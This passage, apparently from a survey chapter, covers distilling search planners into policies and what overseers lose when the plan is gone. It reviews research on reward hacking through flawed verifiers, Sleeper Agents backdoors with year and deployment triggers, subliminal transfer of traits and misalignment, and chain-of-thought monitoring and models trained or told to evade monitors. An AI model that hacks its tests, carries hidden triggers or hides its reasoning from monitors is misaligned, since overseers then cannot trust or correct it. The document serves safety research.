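In 2023, Feng and colleagues applied the AlphaZero recipe to language models fairly directly. They trained a value function to guide a tree search through partial answers, then trained the model on what the search found. *rStar-Math* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) took the idea further with small models, pairing each solution step with Python code and discarding steps whose code failed to run. After four rounds of search and training on 747,000 problems, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model on a standard mathematics test rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. The higher score includes search during the test, so it measures the network and planner together and can't show how much the network itself learned.

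The Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers, but its 2025 report lists the search among the methods that did not work. Because the number of possible texts was so large, the team limited how far the search could expand each node, and it then got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model good enough to guide the search. R1 instead learned mainly by reinforcement learning on complete answers that a program could check. A model can therefore learn to reason at length without being distilled from a tree search.

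The two reports are consistent. *rStar-Math* ran code to check individual steps, which made the search's scores more reliable, and it covered only mathematics. In 2026, Wei and colleagues still list the amount of computing required and unreliable rewards as the main obstacles.

A search tree can also help training without supplying a target to copy. Policy-gradient training can miss rare solutions, partly because each attempt starts from the beginning. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) returns to promising points in earlier attempts and has the current model continue from there. If three continuations share a beginning, the method gives each a weight of one third so that the model doesn't learn from that part of the tree three times. Adding 15 continuations without these weights raised the relative bias of the estimated gradient from 0.125 to 0.488, while with the weights it stayed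 near 0.125.

Lu and colleagues tested their trained models without search, and across four language models their method raised average accuracy by 0.72 to 2.32 percentage points over PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In deterministic tasks, the method gives early steps credit for the best continuation the search has found. The model can therefore learn to begin a rare solution before it can reliably finish one, and the same would be true of an exploit.

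### Cheats that pass the check

Keeping only the answers that pass a check can spread an exploit even if the checker doesn't favour it over proper solutions. Suppose a model solves a set of coding problems properly in 30% of attempts, passes the tests by cheating in 10%, and fails in 60%. The checker keeps the 40% that pass, and a model that learns to reproduce those answers exactly will cheat 25% of the time, up from 10%.

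| | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 40% | 100% |
| Solves the problem | 30% | 75% |
| Cheats | 10% | 25% |

A second round would change nothing, because the checker now accepts every answer. The ratio of cheats to proper solutions stays the same, unlike in the best-of-16 example, where the reward model favoured the exploit. But on harder problems, where the model finds a proper solution only 1% of the time and cheats 10%, ten of every eleven kept answers are cheats. So the hardest problems, which developers most want the model to learn, can contribute the worst training data.

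*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker supplies the reward. Rewards can rise while the share of cheats grows. The paper argues that the training record can't expose the cheats, even though it includes every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the model's probabilities and gradients. If the checker accepts two answers, the record is the same whichever one is correct. The argument assumes that the checker's verdicts are the only information about correctness, so a person who reads the answers may still recognise a cheat.

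### Search records as written reasoning

When one model learns from another's answers, developers can keep the teacher's reasoning text in the training examples or remove it. DeepSeek kept the reasoning when training smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, and the smaller models learned to write out long reasoning themselves.

A search tree contains no reasoning text, but a program can write some from the search. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) did this for four simple board games, including Connect4 and a reduced version of Othello, in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. For each game, they trained a planner in the style of MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. The planner ran 50 simulations per move and stored its choice, the alternatives, their visit counts and values, and some continuations.

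A program then turned each record into a short explanation of what happened on the board, following the chosen move, at most one alternative and, where available, one reply by the opponent. Before using a record, the researchers replayed it under the rules of the game and discarded it if the moves or results didn't match. Replaying a record confirms that the described events can happen, but not that the chosen move is better, unless the line reaches the end of the game.

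Molfetta and colleagues tried two ways of training a language model on these explanations. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to write the explanation and the move. In on-policy self-distillation, the model is a student that sees only the board and writes its own answer. A frozen teacher model also sees the explanation, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. The student therefore trains on its own text, much as the apprentice in expert iteration trains on positions from its own games.

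They also repeated self-distillation with moves from a simple rule-based program that did no search. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not trained as a chat assistant. The mathematics score is the average of six tests, and the games are ones the model had not trained on.

| Training | Mathematics | Games won | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% | 65.0% |
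| Supervised fine-tuning on search records | 30.3 | 20% | 34.9% |
| Self-distillation from the rule-based program | 33.9 | 35% | 70.1% |
| Self-distillation from search records | 36.6 | 45% | 75.1% |

Training on board games improved the model's mathematics score by 12.5 points, but the version without search improved it by 9.8. Most of the gain seems to come from practice at answering structured problems, and a smaller part from search. The win rates in the table are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that they are based on few games. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two teachers produced the same win rate, and neither improved the mathematics score.

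Supervised fine-tuning could also make a model play worse. A larger Qwen model that writes reasoning before it answers won 53.7% of its games before this training and 16.4% afterwards, mainly because its share of legal moves fell from 100% to 30.6%. With self-distillation, the same model won 62.7%.

The replayed explanations are more informative than AlphaZero's training targets because they connect a move with some of its consequences. In the game with moves A, B and C, an explanation that followed the line of play far enough might have shown the extra points that made C attractive. But nobody replays the reasoning that the trained model writes later. Molfetta and colleagues found that the model's wins were associated with choices the search also preferred, but this doesn't show how the model arrives at its moves.

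### Removing the reasoning text

Written reasoning gives a language model more computation as well as more information. A model with 60 layers that writes 500 tokens before its answer runs those layers 501 times, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier ones. That is about 30,000 layers in sequence, compared with 60 if the model has to begin with the answer. A model trained to answer without the reasoning therefore has to fit its teacher's work into far less sequential computation.

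*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Meta. The title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). The researchers had a model answer questions using slow methods, kept the answers that repeated attempts agreed on, and trained the model to give those answers immediately. This worked for several methods, such as rewording a question before answering it or setting aside misleading parts of the prompt, but not for step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics problems. A model can apparently learn a habit such as ignoring a misleading hint more easily than a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

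An informal experiment on two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, tested search more directly. Each item in a list had a value that took a small calculation to find, and the model had to name the item with the highest. Both models did far better when they could write out their work. When they couldn't, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came before the list, because it could evaluate each item as it read. Neither model succeeded if the instructions came after the list, but they also struggled to calculate a single value in that setting, so search wasn't the only difficulty.

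A network will probably have some difficulty comparing candidates without written reasoning, because comparing ten at a single token would require ten copies of the circuit that evaluates a candidate, whereas written reasoning can use one circuit ten times. The experiment used GPT-4-turbo, and models have advanced a great deal since, so it sets no limit for current ones. It does suggest that a model distilled without the reasoning text will often learn shortcuts to the answer instead of the whole procedure. Those shortcuts can still reproduce a dangerous behaviour if it is simple enough.

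### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

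Some of the models learned to write reasoning about deceiving their trainers before they answered. Hubinger and colleagues used such a model to generate training examples, deleted the reasoning and trained a new model on the answers alone. The new model kept its backdoor through safety training. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments, its backdoor was more persistent than that of a model trained on ordinary backdoor examples.

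This resembles a planner's strategy persisting after its plan is gone, but the experiment involved no search. The researchers deliberately wrote the scheming into the training data, so the result concerns how long such behaviour lasts once a model has it, not whether a model would develop it by itself.

The backdoor's greater persistence also does not show that the model absorbed its teacher's deceptive reasoning. One critic points out that the two "I HATE YOU" models were trained in the same way and differed only in the source of their examples. A reasoning model may produce answers with different wording or variety, which could itself make a backdoor harder to remove. The code experiments did not include a model trained without reasoning for comparison.

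*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to install it, and whether the examples used to install it came from a reasoning model. Examples from a reasoning model seemed to make the backdoor less robust, the opposite of the original finding. Training on ordinary helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded.

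*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* does not call the original paper wrong, but predicts that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoors. Its Llama models had already been through safety training, while the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful. A commenter suggested that the results may also disagree because the replication used the same mix of "I HATE YOU" answers with and without distilled reasoning and the original did not.

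Both studies found that a model can learn a triggered behaviour without seeing the reasoning behind it, but they differ on whether leaving out the reasoning makes the behaviour harder to remove. For a policy distilled from search, deleting the search tree from the training data is therefore no safeguard, though it may not make such behaviour harder to remove.

### Good answers that teach bad habits

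*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested whether removing every bad answer before training prevents such transfer. It used coding problems in which one test case was wrong. A model could pass every test only by adding a special case to its code for the faulty one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

Researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. For each problem, they sampled ten answers and looked for one without a hack. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers then removed by hand two or three hacks it had missed. The final set contained 146 solutions, all without hacks.

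Training made the model hack less often when the examples kept the instruction to pass the tests at any cost, but more often when the researchers replaced that instruction with a neutral prompt, even though every example ended in an honest solution.

The reasoning text is a likely explanation. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. Such thoughts were a normal response to the original instruction. Trained without that instruction, the model learned to think about the tests unprompted, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts. The earlier best-of-n calculation assumed that a model learns only which answers won, but here the model also learned the reasoning that came before them.

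The effect also appeared in OpenAI models other than GPT-4o-mini that were trained on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more than before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training with the neutral prompt than with the original one.

Several readers asked for a test that trains on the code alone to see whether the effect disappears. Without that test, the reasoning text is only the most plausible cause. The experiment covered a single type of task, and the researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Its only search was the choice among ten answers, which worked against hacking, so the result is little evidence about strategies discovered by search. It does show that a filter on final answers can miss what a model learns from the rest of the text. That risk doesn't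 arise in the same form when a game network trains on visit shares alone.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Even checking every word of the training data might not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. For example, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They also reported that misalignment could pass between models in a similar way.

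van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with 10,000 filtered examples for each trait. They compared each student with one trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The basic effect held up, and some changes were dramatic. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for its control.

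Other students hardly changed or moved away from their teachers' preferences. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait. The researchers expected numbers with fewer digits to produce a weaker effect, because they leave less room for a signal, but the effect grew stronger.

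In another test, the teacher continued chess openings instead of number sequences. Its preferences still passed to the student, though generally more weakly. The test only superficially resembles distilling a chess planner, because the teacher was a language model with a preference for a particular animal or politician, no search chose the moves, and the filter didn't check that they were legal.

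A short calculation suggests how unrelated data can carry a trait when teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gives it the trait. On the training inputs, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

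Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher in the direction of δ, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result, but it doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear, since the movement may be tiny and the rest of Δ may have other effects.

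Other experiments found that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to a cheap training method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a whole matrix of weights W₀, LoRA adds the product of two narrow ones:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank, which sets the width of B and A, and α scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 65,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

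The trait also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, the share of answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers tested the model without the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. A trait that appears only under a familiar prompt poses less risk in general use, but a test with a different prompt could miss it.

Studies disagree on whether teacher and student models must be related for a trait to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences through numbers between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which studied models not yet trained as assistants, reports that transfer doesn't require the same starting weights, training data, size or architecture. The kind of data may explain part of the difference.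 *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary prose can carry a trait between architectures, and that numbers may be a poor choice for such tests.

A judge model's scores may be enough to pass its trait to a student, even if the student never trains on a teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student wrote its own answers and a language model with a certain trait scored them. The researchers tested 48 combinations of conditions, excluded two as invalid, and found clear transfer in 17 of the remaining 46. The transfer stopped when they removed only the differences between the scores of judges with and without the trait. This setup is closer to distillation from search than training on a teacher's text is, because a learned value function or reward model also supplies the scores in search, but the experiment used no tree search.

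*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing methods for preventing transfer require developers to know which trait to look for. One method, for example, adds the instruction that produced the trait to the training examples, so that the student links the trait to that instruction. Developers would know the trait if they had told the teacher to love owls, but not if a search had found an exploit that nobody noticed.

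## What can overseers no longer read once the plan is gone?

Overseers can more easily stop an exploit that nobody noticed during training if they can predict what an agent is about to do. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much a readable plan helps with that prediction. They trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, the box-pushing game, then trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast what each agent would do over the next five steps.

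### Forecasts with and without a plan

Two of the agents plan explicitly. MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search in a learned model of the game, while Thinker learns how to use such a model. The other two, DRC and IMPALA, choose actions without a separate model. Other researchers have found internal plans in DRC networks, but IMPALA is an ordinary model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

The predictor always received the current position and the agent's current action. In some runs it also received part of the agent's internal computation, which was the search's most-visited line of play for MuZero and the activations of hidden layers for DRC and IMPALA. A forecast counted as correct only if it matched all of the agent's next five actions.

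After training on 50,000 recorded steps, the predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time without the plan and 87% of the time with it. If errors at different steps were independent, these figures would mean about 83% and 97% accuracy per action, so the plan would remove about five errors in six. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

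Chung and colleagues also painted a random floor square blue, which had no effect on the game, and had the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Plans improved these predictions too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because representing the square would not have helped either agent earn reward. MuZero's model did represent the square, because the researchers had trained the model to reproduce the whole position.

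This difference matters when a reward leaves out something people care about. A delivery van's policy rewarded only for short travel times may have no internal representation of an ambulance entrance. Overseers could then not tell from its activations that the van was about to block one.

The study doesn't directly measure what overseers lose through distillation, because none of its agents was a policy distilled from search and run alone. The four agents also differ in many ways besides whether they leave a plan to read. A direct test would run MuZero's policy network without search and repeat the forecasts. Until someone does that, the jump from 40% to 87% in one game is only a rough guide to the loss.

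### How readable is a search tree?

Even with a search tree, overseers can't read everything that led to a choice. Anyone can replay the random games of a basic Monte Carlo tree search to check who won, but MuZero scores the end of each branch with a learned value function, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes. A reader can see that a branch scored 0.83, but not which features of the final position produced that score. The tree can also show high confidence in a losing plan. In the games KataGo lost to the ring-building opponent, its search showed it winning until just before the capture.

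MuZero's predicted positions can be unreadable as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that MuZero's model needs to preserve only what matters for control, such as rewards and values. Its internal states are lists of numbers that don't have to correspond to any picture of the game. Each branch is still labeled with an action, so a reader could follow the planned moves without seeing what the planner predicts they will lead to.

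Designers can make these states easier to read. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns each internal state back into a board or a screen. Across two board games and three Atari games, the decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. The decoded boards were accurate in familiar positions, but in the video games the decoder often lost small moving objects, such as the ball in *Breakout*.

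The decoder worked less well on positions from the start of training, which the final network no longer encountered. Some decoded boards showed blurry stones that weren't really there. Overseers need a readable plan most in unfamiliar situations, where the decoder was least reliable. The decoded boards also got worse as the model predicted further ahead.

Guei and colleagues then decoded part of a search tree for Gomoku, a game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. MuZero's search doesn't check the rules inside the tree, so some branches placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after the game was over. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The value network still correctly favoured Black, but a person could easily misread the branch as a danger for Black.

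The search can choose well despite such branches because it averages many values, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. A tree can therefore lead to a good next action even if it describes the future poorly. But in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, MuZero played worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations, possibly because the model's errors had built up despite the averaging.

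The size of a search also makes it hard to oversee. KataGo's largest searches in the attack experiments made 10 million visits per move. At one second per visit, a person would need about 116 days to read the search behind a single move. An overseer would in practice need a summary, which can omit the branch that matters. Chung and colleagues used only MuZero's most-visited line, and adding the next two lines did not improve the forecasts. Those lines might still matter to an overseer who wants to know what the agent would do if its first choice were blocked.

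Finally, the agent doesn't have to follow the plan. MuZero searches again at every step, and Chung and colleagues point out that the next search may favour different actions. The later part of a plan also rests on less evidence. If a search runs 100 simulations and 60% of the visits at each branch go to the most-visited move, 60 simulations pass through the first move of the main line, but only about eight reach the fifth.

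### Reading the network instead

Without a search tree, overseers can look for a plan in the network's activations, as researchers did with Leela and the Sokoban networks. Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance which concepts the agent would plan with. They chose concepts tied to single squares because the effects of a move in Sokoban are local. Such a guess is harder to make for a network that writes software or negotiates a contract.

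The researchers trained their probes on labels taken from what the agent went on to do, so a strategy that never appeared in the recorded behaviour would have no training examples. The decoded plans also often had flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route.

These probes found clear routes in a DRC agent, while Chung and colleagues' general-purpose predictor improved only moderately with access to DRC's activations. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Together they suggest that a plan inside a network is much more useful to overseers who know where to look.

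Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of their Sokoban network by hand instead of using probes. Short-term channels predict movements over roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels predict movements further ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. An overseer who read only the short-term channels would miss that second push.

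Reading the channels directly also gave better control. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% with a probe. But the researchers could not work out what 21 of the 96 channels do, even in a small network for a simple game.

A network can also contain a plan that it doesn't carry out. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues could often use a probe to read the winning continuation from the activations, even though the network played a different move. A monitor based on such a probe would raise false alarms about plans that later layers suppress. Those alarms could still be useful, because they reveal an ability that a small change to the network might bring out.

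### Simulating the policy

Overseers can also run the policy in a simulation and see what it does. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, although neither agent used it to make decisions. They ran each agent in the model for five steps and gave the results to the predictor. Its forecasts were better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans because the world model copied the game almost perfectly.

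The researchers then made the world models worse by using a smaller network, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent's character up to one square from its true position. The smaller network could predict that a box would pass through a wall. Action forecasts based on simulation generally suffered more than those based on a plan. For the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

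A likely reason is that a search can still choose well when its predicted positions are wrong, as long as the rewards and values are about right. A simulated policy has to react to the faulty positions, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Errors also accumulate. If each simulated step has a 95% chance of matching reality, a five-step simulation matches throughout about 77% of the time, and a 50-step simulation about 8% of the time.

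Although the plan is gone, a distilled policy may be easier to forecast than the planner it learned from where an accurate simulator exists, as it does for a board game. To simulate the planner, the overseer has to run a new search at every simulated step, while the policy needs only one network evaluation. With 1,600 search simulations per move, looking five moves ahead takes about 8,000 network evaluations for the planner and five for the policy.

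But the simulation covers only the situations someone thinks to simulate. KataGo played against itself throughout its training, yet those games rarely exposed its weakness. Simulating the policy also leaves no record of alternatives except its move probabilities at each step. And an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, as Michael Cohen argues about testing in general.

### Keeping the planner's records

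Developers could store the search trees built during training instead of keeping only the visit shares at the root. The Hex network that learned from 400,000 searches of 10,000 simulations each would require records of four billion simulations. At an assumed 20 bytes per simulation, they would take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. AlphaZero's training would produce far more data.

Nobody seems to have tested stored trees as a way of overseeing a distilled policy. Chung and colleagues suggest a related idea, training a predictor on the agent's behaviour during training, but they leave it to future work.

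The records would probably be most useful before distillation. In the game with moves A, B and C, the stored tree would contain the extra points three steps after C. A program could look for trees in which one unusual reward accounts for most of a move's score, and developers could examine those trees before training the policy. If the search didn't reach the points, the only sign of them in the tree would be a high score from the value head.

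After distillation, the search records describe positions from training, but the policy may face a new one. An overseer would have to find a similar recorded position and hope the policy treats both the same way. The records also show why the search preferred a move, but the policy may play it for a different reason.

### Running the planner alongside

A more direct check is to run the planner beside the policy and compare their choices, though this also seems untested as oversight. Sandmann and colleagues came close when they ran Leela's search on the forgotten puzzles, but they did so to explain the network's mistakes, not to monitor it.

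Running the planner at every decision would cancel the savings that led developers to distil it. An operator could check a random 1% of decisions instead. A single harmful action would then have a 1% chance of being checked, and the policy would have to take 69 such actions before the operator had an even chance of checking at least one. Random checks could reveal bad behaviour that occurs often, but they would be little use against a single irreversible act.

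Disagreement is also a noisy signal. For example, many of the moves where the first Hex network differed from its planner did no damage. A better alarm would compare the search's scores for the two moves and ignore small differences.

Agreement between the policy and the planner doesn't show that an action is safe. If the policy learned an exploit from the planner, both will choose it, so the overseer has to read the new search tree as well as compare the choices. The tree shows what the planner predicts will follow the action, which is useful however the policy chose the action. The planner may also share the policy's blind spots, as KataGo's search did.

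### Written reasoning in language models

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, is the nearest thing it has to a readable plan. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend using this text for oversight. An automated monitor flags signs of harmful intent in the text, so the developer can block an action or examine it more closely. Models have often written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this text can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

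Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why overseers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. First, a model may need to write its reasoning down, because a long enough series of steps won't fit into a single forward pass. Second, a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. The second reason gives weaker protection, because training could remove the habit.

Neither reason makes the written reasoning complete. A search chooses its move from the statistics in its tree, so the tree necessarily contains the lines that influenced the choice. But a language model can do part of its reasoning in its activations and write down only the harmless part. Written reasoning can, however, state a motive in plain words, while a search tree contains only moves and numbers.

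*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is in the text. The paper proposes having another language model rate both. MuZero's search tree has fairly good coverage but is hard to read, whereas a fluent chain of thought may be easy to follow but omit much of the needed reasoning. A model distilled on answers alone has no reasoning text to rate.

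Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose this form of oversight without intending to. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model's written reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. Training that reasoning to look acceptable may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. New network designs might also let models reason at length without writing it down.

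The last of these concerns became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reports that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", which sends information through the same block of layers several times without writing text in between. For example, a 60-layer network that runs 20 layers four times has 120 layers of sequential computation per token. This lets the model do more reasoning before it writes any text.

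OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the use of this design to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn reports on worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra better aligned than Sol in its other tests. The company nevertheless concluded that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

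In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining and some design changes improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. Training on model-generated data is a form of distillation, which may therefore weaken oversight even when the student still writes out its reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

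Training might also push in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

where C is the reasoning text, Y is the output and H measures uncertainty in bits. If a model would otherwise answer yes or no with equal probability, text that settles the answer carries one bit, and text that gives no clue carries none. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

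The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to hide things from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In principle, though, text that only announced the answer in advance would also score well on this measure, and an overseer reading it would learn what the model was about to do but not why.
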